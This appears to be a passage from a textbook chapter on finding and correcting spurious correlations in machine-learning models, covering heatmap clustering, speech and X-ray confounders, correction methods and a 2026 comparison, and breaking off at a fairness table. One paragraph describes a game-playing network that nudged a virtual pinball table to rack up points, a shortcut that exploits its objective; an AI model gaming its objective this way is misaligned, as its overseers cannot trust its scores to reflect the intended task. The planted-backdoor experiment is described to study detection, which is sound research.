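A heatmap that highlights a tag gives reason to suspect that the model relies on the tag. To confirm this, one has to change the tag and run the model again. How much harm the reliance does depends on where people use the model.

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, turn the second step into a number. Let X⁻ be the examples without the suspected artefact and h a procedure that adds it. The model's sensitivity to the artefact is the average change in its output:

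S = (1/|X⁻|) · Σ_{x ∈ X⁻} |f(h(x)) − f(x)|

One can also start from the examples that have the artefact and remove it. The two versions can disagree badly, as the horse-and-tag model shows on the earlier test set of 100 tagged horses, 4 tagged pictures without a horse and 96 pictures with neither:

| Model | Average change when adding the tag (96 pictures) | Average change when removing it (104 pictures) |
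|---|---|---|
| Reads only the tag (score = t) | 1 | 1 |
| Reads only the horse (score = h) | 0 | 0 |
| Reads either (score = min(1, h + t)) | 1 | 0.04 |

Someone who only removed tags would conclude that the third model barely uses them. Pasting the tag onto the sports car was valuable in the PASCAL VOC test because a classifier that could recognise horse images from either the tag or the horse itself would have passed the removal test.

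The harm can range from none to a useless model. The third model's accuracy, for example, would be 100% in an archive without tags but only 50% in one where every picture has a tag and half show horses. In the published tests of the PASCAL VOC classifier, researchers edited individual pictures, which confirms that the classifier relies on the tag but doesn't measure how much harm this does. On the benchmark itself, erasing every tag could add errors only on the fifth of the horse pictures that had one.

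The garbage-truck class in ImageNet shows why the last step needs its own evidence. Training pictures in this class often have a watermark in the bottom-left corner, and a VGG-16 network relied on it. The test pictures don't have the watermark, so relying on it would lower test accuracy. Samek and colleagues point this out in a footnote, correcting their earlier statement that such a watermark artificially improves accuracy on the benchmark.

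### Huskies in the snow

Accounts of dataset bias often pair the horse tag example with a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME, deliberately trained that classifier to be biased for a user study. They picked 20 training pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Samek and colleagues cover both examples in a single sentence and don't mention that the snow bias was deliberate.

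"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes an experiment in which 27 graduate students saw ten predictions from a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies. The classifier got two wrong, a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Before seeing explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

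The study is good evidence that an explanation can help people recognise an obvious fault in a handful of examples, but the researchers did not discover bias in a real dataset. They chose a fault that LIME could display and picked predictions that made it visible. Nearly half the students had thought of snow before seeing any explanation.

### Clustering the heatmaps

Researchers came across the horse tag by inspecting heatmaps one at a time, which works if the confounder is common. If a fifth of the horse pictures have the tag, ten randomly chosen heatmaps have an 89% chance of including at least one tagged picture. If only 1% have it, the chance is below 10%, and a person would have to look at about 300 heatmaps to raise it to 95%. Doing this for each of ImageNet's thousand classes would take about 300,000 heatmaps.

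Lapuschkin and colleagues automated part of the search with SpRAy, short for Spectral Relevance Analysis:

1. Compute a heatmap for every picture of a class. The original method uses relevance propagation, but Samek and colleagues point out that any attribution method would do.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, such as 20 × 20 cells, and normalise them so that small differences between pixels don't matter.
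3. Link each heatmap to the ones most similar to it, and record the links in a table W.
4. Calculate L = D − W, where D lists how strongly each heatmap is linked to the rest, and find the eigenvalues of L, numbers that reveal how many groups the heatmaps form.
5. Show a person the heatmaps in each group.

The number of zero eigenvalues of L equals the number of separate groups of heatmaps. Suppose heatmaps 1 and 2 highlight a horse, heatmaps 3 and 4 highlight a tag, and only the heatmaps within each pair are similar, with a similarity of 1. The eigenvalues are then 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. Real groups usually overlap a little. If heatmaps 2 and 3 also had a similarity of 0.1, the eigenvalues would be 0, 0.10, 2 and 2.10. The second is no longer zero, but the big jump after it still indicates two groups.

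SpRAy found four groups of heatmaps for the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures. One group highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted the hurdles at riding competitions. The other two highlighted the tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones. When Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered the photographs instead of the heatmaps, the groups reflected colours and scenes, and the tagged pictures did not stand out. The deep network's heatmaps for horses formed only one main group.

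These groups mostly confirmed what the researchers already knew. The deep network's pictures of aeroplanes were a better test of SpRAy. The network needs square inputs, so the software had filled the space beside each photograph by repeating its border pixels. For aeroplanes, this usually produced a plain blue strip of sky, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers had earlier examined heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand and missed this. Changing how the software filled the borders strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the finding. The flaw was introduced when the data was prepared, so nobody could have found it in the original photographs.

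SpRAy clusters a model's strategies without any human interaction, as Lapuschkin and colleagues write, but a person still has to decide what each group means and whether it is a fault. For example, a model that counts hurdles as evidence of a horse may be acceptable for sorting sports photographs. Samek and colleagues found an age classifier that counted broad smiles as evidence against being over 60, although a smile is not a sign of age.

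### A search through ImageNet

Reading the eigenvalues of a thousand classes by hand is slow, so Anders and colleagues gave each class a single score for how clearly its heatmaps separate into groups. It compares the spread between the groups with the spread inside them. In one dimension, with μ_k as the average of group k and μ as the overall average, the two quantities are

between = Σ_k (μ_k − μ)², within = Σ_k Σ_i (x_i − μ_k)²

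The groups {0, 2} and {10, 12} have averages of 1 and 11, so the spread between them is 50 and the spread within them is 4, a ratio of 12.5. For {0, 2} and {3, 5}, the ratio is only 1.1. The full method uses many dimensions and averages the score over several ways of dividing the heatmaps into groups.

Anders and colleagues applied this to VGG-16 on ImageNet. The garbage-truck watermark formed a group far from the rest of its class. The class "carton" had two watermarks, one in Chinese characters in the middle of the picture and one in Latin letters at the bottom right. The Latin-letter watermark also appeared in other classes. In the class "stole", a group of heatmaps highlighted the heads of shop mannequins. "Laptop" had one of the highest scores because it contained many near-copies of one digital image, with different patterns on the lid.

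To check the ranking, they looked for confounders by hand in the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. Within the top 20, a higher score was a strong sign of a confounder. In the other two sets, the score predicted confounders little better than guessing, and even some of the lowest-scoring classes had one. A high score is therefore a good reason to inspect a class, but a low score doesn't rule out a confounder. The people checking relied on their own understanding of the labels, so they could also have missed some confounders.

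An experiment with handwritten digits gives a firmer estimate of what SpRAy misses, because Anders and colleagues planted the confounder themselves. They made ten datasets, colouring a fifth of the examples of one digit in each. They trained a network on each dataset and tested it on digits that all had the colour. SpRAy gave a high score to six of the ten digits. For five of these, the warning was right, because the network's accuracy on coloured digits had dropped below 30%. For the sixth, the digit 1, the colour caused comparatively little confusion. The most important failure was the digit 8, which scored close to zero even though its network often mistook other coloured digits for an 8.

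*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) found that SpRAy has more difficulty when the confounder is complex or one of the groups is very small.

### Searching activations, concepts and errors

Clustering heatmaps is more work than looking for odd pictures directly, and Anders and colleagues tested whether the simpler approach was enough. They added a small grey patch to ordinary photographs in two ways. First, they added it to a quarter of the aeroplane pictures. Second, they added it to a tenth of all pictures and relabelled those pictures "aeroplane", as an attacker would to plant a secret trigger, known as a backdoor. They then used an existing method to search the network's activations for outliers among the pictures labelled "aeroplane".

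An ordinary outlier search found the backdoor pictures perfectly, with an AUC of 1, but its AUC for the patch on real aeroplanes was barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. A frog labelled "aeroplane" looks out of place among aeroplanes, whereas a real aeroplane with a patch in the corner still looks much like the others. Natural confounders resemble the patch on real aeroplanes, so they are harder to find than deliberate sabotage. The experiment explains why an ordinary outlier search fails, but it doesn't prove that SpRAy would have succeeded, because Anders and colleagues tested SpRAy on other data.

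Searching by concept starts from what the network detects. Concept relevance propagation traced one watermark detector through several ImageNet classes, and SemanticLens lets a user find "watermark" by typing the word. This works for confounders that have a name, whereas clustering heatmaps can reveal confounders that nobody has named in advance, such as the blue strips beside the aeroplanes.

Other methods group a model's mistakes without using explanations. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) places pictures in a space shared with text, as SemanticLens does, and looks for groups of similar pictures on which the model does badly. It then uses the text in that space to caption each group. In 1,235 test settings where the group the model handled badly was already known, Domino identified the right group in 36%, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and its caption gave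 the group's exact name in 35%.

So the best of these methods still missed most of the weak groups. Searching by errors also works only if the test set includes pictures that the model gets wrong. In the horse-and-tag test set, the four mistakes are all tagged pictures without a horse, and a person who saw them side by side would spot the tag at once. Without those four pictures, there would be no errors to group. A heatmap can reveal the tag even in a picture that the model gets right, so the two kinds of search complement each other.

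### Chest X-rays

Medical datasets are especially prone to confounders because they are small and combine records from different hospitals and machines. Delzer and Bender describe a network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that relied on markers specific to each hospital. The hospitals had different rates of pneumonia, so recognising the hospital helped the network predict the disease.

To see how strong this effect can be, suppose a dataset has 100 X-rays from each of two hospitals, and 30 patients at the first have pneumonia but only 1 at the second. A model that uses only the marker scores every X-ray from the first hospital above every one from the second. Its AUC over the whole dataset is 0.78, which would suggest a moderately useful diagnostic tool, but within either hospital it is 0.5, no better than chance. Calculating the AUC separately for each hospital reveals the problem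 without a heatmap, but only if someone has recorded where each X-ray came from and thinks to check.

*All I Hear is Noise?* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026) describes an earlier study that also found shortcuts, by covering the lungs in X-rays of COVID-19 patients. Certain classifiers performed just as well with the lungs hidden, so they must have used something outside them. The researchers didn't need to guess what the confounder was, because they hid the legitimate evidence instead of a suspicious feature.

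### Silence in recordings of patients

Jouaiti and Ma applied the same idea to speech. Many researchers hope to diagnose depression or Parkinson's disease from a patient's voice. An earlier study had found that a classifier could detect Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from the silent parts of one collection of recordings. Jouaiti and Ma tested five other widely used collections. For each one, they trained classifiers on the full recordings, on only the first second, and on only the parts that speech-detection software had marked as containing no speech. They represented the sound as 6,373 acoustic measurements, as 88 acoustic measurements, or as the output of wav2vec 2.0, a neural network for speech.

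The table gives F1 scores for full recordings and then for silence only. F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases that it finds, and a perfect score is 1. Jouaiti and Ma averaged F1 over the classes, weighting each class by its size.

| Collection | People | 6,373 measurements | 88 measurements | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO (dysarthria, a speech-muscle disorder) | 15 | 0.72, 0.82 | 0.82, 0.90 | 0.87, 0.90 |
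| DAIC-WOZ (depression) | 275 | 0.66, 0.67 | 0.75, 0.66 | 0.74, 0.74 |
| UCLASS (place of recording) | 128 | 0.76, 0.83 | 0.68, 0.71 | 0.85, 0.89 |
| MDVR-KCL (Parkinson's disease) | 37 | 0.87, 0.52 | 0.74, 0.59 | 0.74, 0.46 |
| Neurovoz (Parkinson's disease) | 112 | 0.72, 0.71 | 0.69, 0.68 | 0.75, 0.65 |

Silence did as well as or better than the full recording in 8 of the 15 comparisons, six of them from TORGO and UCLASS. For MDVR-KCL, silence did much worse with every description of the sound, as expected if the classifiers relied on speech. The abstract's statement that silence "frequently matched or exceeded" full audio across all datasets doesn't hold for these unprocessed recordings. After noise reduction, silence beat full audio on MDVR-KCL by 0.87 to 0.73 with the largest set of measurements, but not with the other two descriptions.

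Several of the scores come from tests on very few people. Jouaiti and Ma tested on about a fifth of the speakers in each collection, roughly three people for TORGO and seven for MDVR-KCL, so one unusual speaker could change either result considerably.

The depression scores are also weak evidence because about 76% of the people in DAIC-WOZ are not depressed, so a classifier that always answered "not depressed" would have an F1 score of about 0.66. The silence-only scores of 0.66 to 0.74 are barely better than that, and so are the scores for full recordings. UCLASS contains only people who stutter, so the classifiers predicted where each recording took place. Scores of up to 0.89 from silence show that the sites left an audible trace. That trace would become a confounder if one site had recorded the patients and another the healthy volunteers.

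The evidence is strongest for TORGO, where silence outperformed speech in every comparison, though the dataset has very few speakers. "Silence" here means whatever the software failed to recognise as speech, so it could include laboured breathing that is a symptom of the disorder. Jouaiti and Ma acknowledge that they have not identified the cues or shown that these cues account for all of the performance.

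### What Shapley values added

Most of the evidence of bias in this study came from restricting the input. Jouaiti and Ma then computed Shapley values to explain the TORGO classifiers that used 88 measurements. The most important measurements concerned loudness, which was a plausible confounder because it depends on the distance to the microphone and the recording level as well as on the speaker.

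They tested this by rescaling every recording to the same average loudness and retraining the classifier. The F1 score rose from 0.90 to 0.92 for silence and from 0.82 to 0.83 for full recordings. Other measurements, including the variation in one of the voice's resonant frequencies, now ranked highest by Shapley value. The explanation had identified something the first classifier used, but removing it did not lower the scores because the data contained other cues that worked just as well.

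The horse-and-tag model behaves the same way when either feature is enough. Repeating the silence test after correcting loudness showed that the problem was still there. A developer who looked only at the Shapley values would have blamed loudness and declared the dataset repaired after that correction.

But a silence test can't show what a particular classifier relies on, which requires explaining that classifier or changing its inputs. Jouaiti and Ma trained new classifiers on the silent parts, which shows that the recordings contain usable cues outside speech. A classifier trained on full recordings might rely on the speech instead, though.

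### Models trained without labels

Models can rely on spurious correlations even when they learn without labels. *Explainable AI Reveals Clever Hans Effects in Unsupervised Learning Models* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2025) examines models that learn general-purpose descriptions of images, and others that learn what normal images look like so that they can flag unusual ones. These models have no class score to divide among the pixels. For the first kind, an explanation can instead show which parts of two images make their descriptions similar.

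Kauffmann and colleagues found that Clever Hans effects were widespread in both kinds of model. Classifiers and detectors built on these models lost significant accuracy on medical images and industrial inspection photographs when conditions changed in plausible ways. Bender and colleagues mention related studies of large models for tissue samples, whose descriptions of an image encode which scanner or laboratory produced it.

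This makes it more important to find bias early, because a general-purpose model may serve as the basis of many classifiers, and each can inherit its shortcuts. A developer who carefully checks the labels of a small medical dataset may also still end up with a confounder from a much larger dataset they have never seen.

### Confounders that nobody suspects

Researchers tend to publish successes like the horse tag, the blue strips and the watermarks, so these cases don't show how often an explanation fails to expose a confounder. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted artefacts in images and trained models until they could verify that the models relied on those artefacts. They then tested whether attributions, concept-based explanations and rankings of influential training examples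 would alert a user who didn't know what to look for.

None of the three was effective when the artefact was unknown, and they did particularly badly with one that is hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution methods also raised false alarms, pointing to an artefact that the model didn't use.

Finding bias this way is difficult partly because a user who doesn't know about a tag can't choose pictures that contain one. In the horse-and-tag model, an untagged horse has a score of 1, and occlusion, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients with an empty picture as the baseline all correctly attribute the whole score to the horse. The heatmap is faithful, but it doesn't show that the model would also call a tagged car a horse.

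Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Right for the Wrong Reason*. They added three types of artificial confounder to chest X-rays and tested five post-hoc methods and one interpretable model. SHAP and the interpretable model did best, and the researchers consider both reliable enough to identify faulty behaviour. The two results can be reconciled because the studies tested different uses of explanations. Sun and her co-authors knew what they had added to the X-rays and could check whether an explanation pointed to it, so their experiment supports using explanations to follow up a suspicion. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations can prompt that suspicion, which is much harder.

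SpRAy partly addresses their objection, because it covers every picture in a class, including the tagged ones, and its user doesn't need to know what the confounder is. It can still miss a confounder that the network clearly uses, as it did with the digit 8.

### Biases without a place in the picture

Blur was hard to detect because it has no location. Suppose a dataset's horse pictures are brighter than the rest, and a model scores "horse" by the average brightness of the d pixels:

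f(x) = (1/d) · Σ_i x_i

Suppose a model's output is the average brightness of a photograph's d pixels. From a black baseline, every attribution method that is exact for linear models gives pixel i the value x_i/d, so the heatmap is a faint copy of the photograph. If the photograph shows a horse, a viewer will see its outline in the heatmap and may conclude that the model recognises horses. The attribution is correct for every pixel, but the heatmap doesn't show that only the average matters. Heatmaps hide a model's reliance on colour casts and scanner noise in the same way. Changing the brightness of the whole photograph and running the model again would show that the output depends on brightness.

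A heatmap can't highlight a feature that the network ignores, although an attentive viewer may notice its absence. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a network that had learned to play a pinball video game extremely well, and found that its heatmaps ignored the flippers. The network didn't need them because it moved the ball next to a high-scoring switch and nudged the virtual table so that the ball kept rolling over it, a tactic that would have ended the game on most real machines. The researchers could interpret this absence because they knew how people play pinball.

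A bias that every example shares is harder still. If all the horse pictures have a tag, their heatmaps may all highlight it, but SpRAy will find a single group with nothing unusual about it. It gets worse if every picture in the dataset has a tag, with or without a horse. Consider a model that needs both features:

score = max(0, h + t − 1)

On this dataset t is always 1, so the score equals h and the model is never wrong. Expected Gradients, which takes its baselines from the dataset, gives the tag exactly 0 because the tag never differs from the baseline. Yet the model would never detect a horse in an archive without tags. Covering the tag with a grey patch would reveal this dependence, since the score would drop from 1 to 0. But if all the X-rays in a dataset come from the same machine, a patch can't cover the machine's effect on the images, and the only way to find out whether the model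 depends on that effect is to test it on X-rays from another machine.

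## Correcting a model that relies on a biased dataset

Removing one confounder can lead a model to rely on another. Samek and colleagues took a VGG-16 network pretrained on ImageNet and trained it on Adience, a collection of 26,580 face pictures, to sort faces into eight age groups. It classified 56.5% of test pictures correctly, but heatmaps showed that it used a broad smile as evidence against the oldest group, 60 and over.

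The researchers then added a training stage on about 260,000 celebrity pictures with a more even spread of ages, assuming that older celebrities smile more often at public events. Accuracy rose to 63.0%, and in the examples they show, a smile no longer counted against being over 60. However, the network now associated glasses with older men, which the higher accuracy would not have revealed. Samek and colleagues recommend checking and improving a model repeatedly. The rise in accuracy also doesn't measure how much relying on smiles had reduced it, because the extra stage gave the network about ten times as many faces to learn from.

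More targeted corrections change the data, the training loss, the network's activations or its last layer.

### Changing the data

The simplest correction is to delete the pictures that contain the confounder and retrain the model. Anders and colleagues object that this also discards the useful features in those pictures. If the horse-and-tag test set were used for training, deleting every tagged picture would leave no horses.

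Rebalancing keeps the pictures but requires group labels, which record both the class and the confounder for each picture. In the horse-and-tag data, showing the model the four tagged pictures without a horse 25 times as often would balance the tagged pictures, but there are no pictures of untagged horses to reweight.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), from Bender and colleagues, adds generated pictures instead:

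1. Take a picture and generate a counterfactual that the model puts in another class.
2. Ask a teacher, such as a human expert, whether the true class has changed.
3. If it hasn't, add the new picture to the training data with its original label.
4. Retrain the model, and repeat if necessary.

Given a picture with neither a horse nor a tag, the generator may add a tag to make the horse-and-tag model answer "horse". The teacher sees no horse and labels the picture "no horse". The training data then gains an example with a tag but no horse, which is the group where the model fails. The teacher has to recognise horses but doesn't need to suspect that the model relies on tags.

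CFKD depends heavily on the generator. On a synthetic dataset, it raised accuracy from 51.1% to 94.5% with one generator and left it at 51.1% with another. When the teacher answered at random, the corrected model did no better than guessing, so the benefit came from the teacher's knowledge and not just the extra images.

### Penalising the wrong reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add a penalty to the training loss for using features that a person has marked as irrelevant. Apart from the usual penalty on large weights, the loss is

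L = −Σ_n log p_n + λ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log p_nk)²

Here p_nk is the probability the model gives class k for example n, and p_n is its probability for the correct class. The mask A_nd is 1 where feature d should not matter and 0 elsewhere. The second term pushes the slopes towards zero where A_nd is 1.

One experiment used images of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square revealed the digit in the training data but was random in the test data. An ordinary network got 55% of the test digits right, compared with 96% when there were no squares. Penalising the network for relying on the squares restored its accuracy to 96%.

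Choosing λ is difficult because the validation data, the examples set aside for comparing settings, usually contain the same confounder, so a model can score well on them by relying on it. Ross and colleagues suggest raising λ until the two terms are about the same size.

The penalty can also miss the confounder. In a picture of a horse with a tag, the horse-and-tag model's slope for the tag is already 0, so marking the tag has no effect. The slope is 1 in a picture with neither feature, but to penalize it, an annotator would have to mark an empty corner. Anders and colleagues warn more generally that a better-looking explanation doesn't guarantee a corrected model, because researchers have shown that a network's heatmaps can be changed almost at will while its predictions stay the same.

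Masks are no use for a confounder such as brightness, which covers the whole picture. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, penalise sensitivity to a concept vector v instead. Their method, RR-ClArC, adds the term

(∇_a f(a) · v)²

where a is the list of activations at a chosen layer. It needs only a yes-or-no label for whether each picture contains the confounder. The layers up to the chosen one stay frozen during retraining so that v keeps its meaning.

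VGG-16 was trained on a bone-age dataset in which the hand X-rays of one age group had been brightened, then tested on X-rays that were all brightened. Its accuracy was 49.8% before correction, 49.8% with the mask penalty and 77.7% with RR-ClArC.

The penalty depends on the direction of the vector. As in the TCAV example, if every example of a tag also shows a horse, the vector for the tag may be (0.71, 0.71) instead of (0, 1). A model that correctly uses only the horse then gets a penalty of 0.5, which pushes it away from using the horse.

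Dreyer and colleagues found that vectors from linear classifiers often pointed in the wrong direction. Their cosine similarity to the true direction averaged below 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match. A vector calculated from the covariance between the activations and the confounder labels scored above 0.9.

### Editing the activations or the last layer

RR-ClArC extends an earlier framework by Anders and colleagues, Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC). One of its methods, P-ClArC, removes the confounder from the activations while the model is running:

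a′ = a − v · vᵀ(a − z)

The vector v has length 1, and z is the average activation of pictures without the confounder. With v = (0, 1) and z = (0, 0), a tagged horse changes from (1, 1) to (1, 0), which removes only the tag. With the misdirected vector (0.71, 0.71), it changes to (0, 0), which removes the horse too. P-ClArC can work without retraining. A-ClArC instead adds the confounder to the activations of every picture during further training, so that the confounder no longer helps the model tell the classes apart.

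*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) proposes deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains only the last layer on a small set of examples where the spurious correlation doesn't hold. If the last layer receives separate signals for the horse and the tag, retraining on a balanced set reduces the tag's weight to zero. Retraining took only minutes on one graphics processor, even for large networks trained on ImageNet.

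DFR assumes that the last layer still contains the useful features. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks sometimes discard them earlier. Selecting features from all layers significantly improved accuracy for the worst-performing group on several benchmarks.

### Training for the worst group

Like DFR, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) uses no explanations. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which a small group barely affects. Group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

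min_θ max_g L_g(θ)

where L_g is the average loss in group g and θ stands for the model's weights. The usual version trains on all groups but gives more weight to those with high losses. It needs a group label for every training and validation example.

A large network can reach a low training loss under group DRO by memorising the few minority examples, without learning the task. Developers therefore combine group DRO with strong limits on the size of the weights, and often stop training early.

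### The 2026 comparison

Delzer and Bender compared five of these methods in April 2026 on small datasets with very strong spurious correlations. The tasks and confounders were:

- Squares: judge the brightness of a small square, with the background brightness as the confounder.
- CelebA Smiling: detect smiles in celebrity portraits, with the opacity of an added watermark as the confounder.
- CelebA Blond: detect blond hair, with the person's sex as the confounder.
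- Camelyon17: detect breast-cancer metastases in tissue images, with each hospital's colour cast as the confounder.
- Follicles: tell growing ovarian follicles from dormant ones, with their size as the confounder.

The first four datasets had two versions. In the symmetric version, the confounder matched the class in 98% of each class's pictures. In the asymmetric version, it was split 98 to 2 in one class and evenly in the other. Each version had 800 training pictures and 200 validation pictures, so a minority group had 8 training and 2 validation examples. The Follicles dataset kept its natural, weaker correlation.

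The starting models were ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch. The model for symmetric Squares correctly classified 97.5% of the validation images, but only 51.1% of a balanced test set.

The table gives the average accuracy over the four groups, in per cent. The methods that need group labels used the true ones, while CFKD doesn't use group labels.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
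|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
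| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Mean | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |

CFKD came first on six of the nine datasets, and on average it beat RR-ClArC by about 5 percentage points and group DRO by about 13. Its lead was smaller in worst-group accuracy, where it came first on only four datasets. On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD left average accuracy unchanged and reduced worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, while group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 75.6%. Delzer and Bender could not find out why CFKD failed there, partly because judging the generated tissue images takes expert knowledge.

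### Labels from SpRAy

Developers rarely have true group labels, so Delzer and Bender repeated the tests with labels from SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps. They got usable labels for only five of the nine datasets:

| Dataset | Uncorrected | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 86.8 | 76.1 | 64.2 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 90.4 | 76.2 | 76.8 | 68.8 |
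| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 57.0 | 64.6 | 59.6 | 54.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.8 | 76.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 68.8 | 78.3 | 73.5 | 76.1 |

CFKD outperformed all four methods on all of these datasets except Camelyon17. The change of labels reduced RR-ClArC's performance the most, and on Follicles RR-ClArC made the model worse than it was before correction.

SpRAy's labels were almost perfect for Squares. For symmetric Smiling, only 20% of the 30 pictures it put in one minority group belonged there. On CelebA Blond, it often grouped portraits by background colour instead of sex. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so the researchers usually drew the groups by hand on a plot, already knowing which confounder to look for. A developer without that knowledge would probably do worse.

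### How far to trust the ranking

Bender led the development of CFKD, and Delzer co-wrote the 2025 paper on it. That paper gives the same scores as the 2026 study for CFKD, P-ClArC and group DRO on the symmetric datasets and Follicles, so the 2026 study isn't an independent replication of those results.

The comparison also favoured CFKD in an important way, because its teacher was a model trained on balanced data, which the other methods never received. A human teacher would have had to judge four counterfactuals for each picture, or about 4,000 for most of the datasets. When Bender and colleagues tested a human teacher on Squares, the model improved, but by less than it did with the trained teacher.

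DFR was at a disadvantage in Delzer and Bender's comparison. Its inventors recommend retraining the last layer on examples the network hasn't seen, but Delzer and Bender used training pictures so that every method had the same data. On most datasets this meant 32 pictures, which the network had often memorised, leaving almost no errors to learn from. DFR did much better on Follicles, where it had 372 pictures. The study is good evidence about correction with very few minority examples, but not about DFR or group DRO when there are hundreds.

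### Choosing a model with two examples

Most correction methods have settings to choose, such as the layer or the strength of the penalty. For every method except CFKD, Delzer and Bender chose the settings with the highest average group accuracy on the validation data, where most minority groups had two pictures.

Suppose a corrected model classifies only half of the pictures in each minority group correctly. The symmetric datasets have four minority pictures for validation, so the model has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right. If a search tries 100 settings that all produce such models, about six will look perfect on the minority groups in validation.

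This affected the results. On Follicles, the search selected a version of P-ClArC that scored 76.6% on the test data, although changing only the type of concept vector would have given 81.1%. For RR-ClArC on symmetric Smiling with SpRAy's labels, one of the 20 best-ranked candidates did about as well as the model chosen with true labels, but the search selected a much worse one. Methods with few settings, such as group DRO, are less affected by this kind of luck.

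CFKD doesn't use group labels to select a model either. It selects the model with the highest feedback accuracy, which is the share of the model's counterfactuals in which the teacher agrees that the class has changed. This measure is less reliable if the teacher makes mistakes or the generated images are poor.

### When the confounder is sometimes evidence

A feature that misleads a model about one class can be legitimate evidence for another. Dreyer and colleagues added timestamps to ImageNet pictures of tench, a kind of fish, and then corrected the model. P-ClArC and A-ClArC suppressed the timestamp for every class, which significantly lowered accuracy on classes such as "digital clock". When RR-ClArC applied its penalty to the tench score alone, accuracy on those classes did not fall.

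Removing a concept can also damage features that share its direction in the activations. In a test on skin lesions, P-ClArC reduced one network's accuracy on unaltered pictures from 84.2% to 19.7%, while RR-ClArC reduced it to 78.7%. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) applies P-ClArC's projection only when a picture meets a set condition, and reports that this does less harm to performance on clean pictures.

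None of these methods can determine whether a feature is legitimate. Biologists define follicle stages by layers of cells, not by size, but growing follicles are larger on average, and sorting the Follicles images by size alone would classify 82% of them correctly. The images come from a test that counts follicles in the offspring of rats exposed to chemicals. If a chemical changed the size of the follicles, a model that relied on size could miscount them.

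## Discrimination between groups of people: what explanations show and hide

A model that relies on a watermark or a hospital marker makes errors on data where that feature is no longer linked to the label. Discrimination between groups of people can be harder to notice, because the pattern may also hold in the test data. Suppose a bank's staff used to refuse more applicants from one ethnic group than their finances justified. The bank's records describe those decisions accurately, so a model that learns to predict them will do well on held-out records while repeating the unfair refusals.

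### Proxies

A model can discriminate between ethnic groups even when ethnicity is not one of its inputs. In proxy discrimination, a model treats groups differently through another feature that is correlated with group membership. Suppose a bank has 100 applicants from each of two ethnic groups, A and B. In group A, 80 live in the north of the city and 20 in the south, and in group B the numbers are reversed. A model that uses only the postcode, and scores the north 1 and the south 0, would lend to 80% of group A and 20% of group B.

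As with BMI in the health-survey example, independent draws give ethnicity a Shapley value of 0 for every applicant, because the model doesn't use it. That zero is faithful to the model, but it doesn't show whether the model treats the two groups equally. With conditional draws, an applicant from group B who lives in the south gets −0.35 for the postcode and −0.15 for ethnicity. These values reveal the correlation, but they would be the same if the bank had a good reason to use postcodes.

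### Splitting the gap between two groups

A model satisfies demographic parity if its outputs don't depend on group membership. A common, weaker check compares only the average scores of the groups. Each applicant's Shapley values add up to their score minus the same overall average, so one can average them within each group and subtract:

E[f | A] − E[f | B] = Σ_i ( E[φ_i | A] − E[φ_i | B] )

Each term on the right is one feature's contribution to the gap. *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) computes such contributions by explaining a reweighted score, f(x) · (−1)^a / p(a), where a is 0 for one group and 1 for the other, and p(a) is the group's share of the data. Dividing by p(a) cancels the effect of group size, so the reweighted score averages to group 0's mean score minus group 1's.

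Suppose the bank now uses a fuller model:

score = 20 × (lives in the north) + income in £1,000s + 2 × years in current job

| Feature | Average, group A | Average, group B | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
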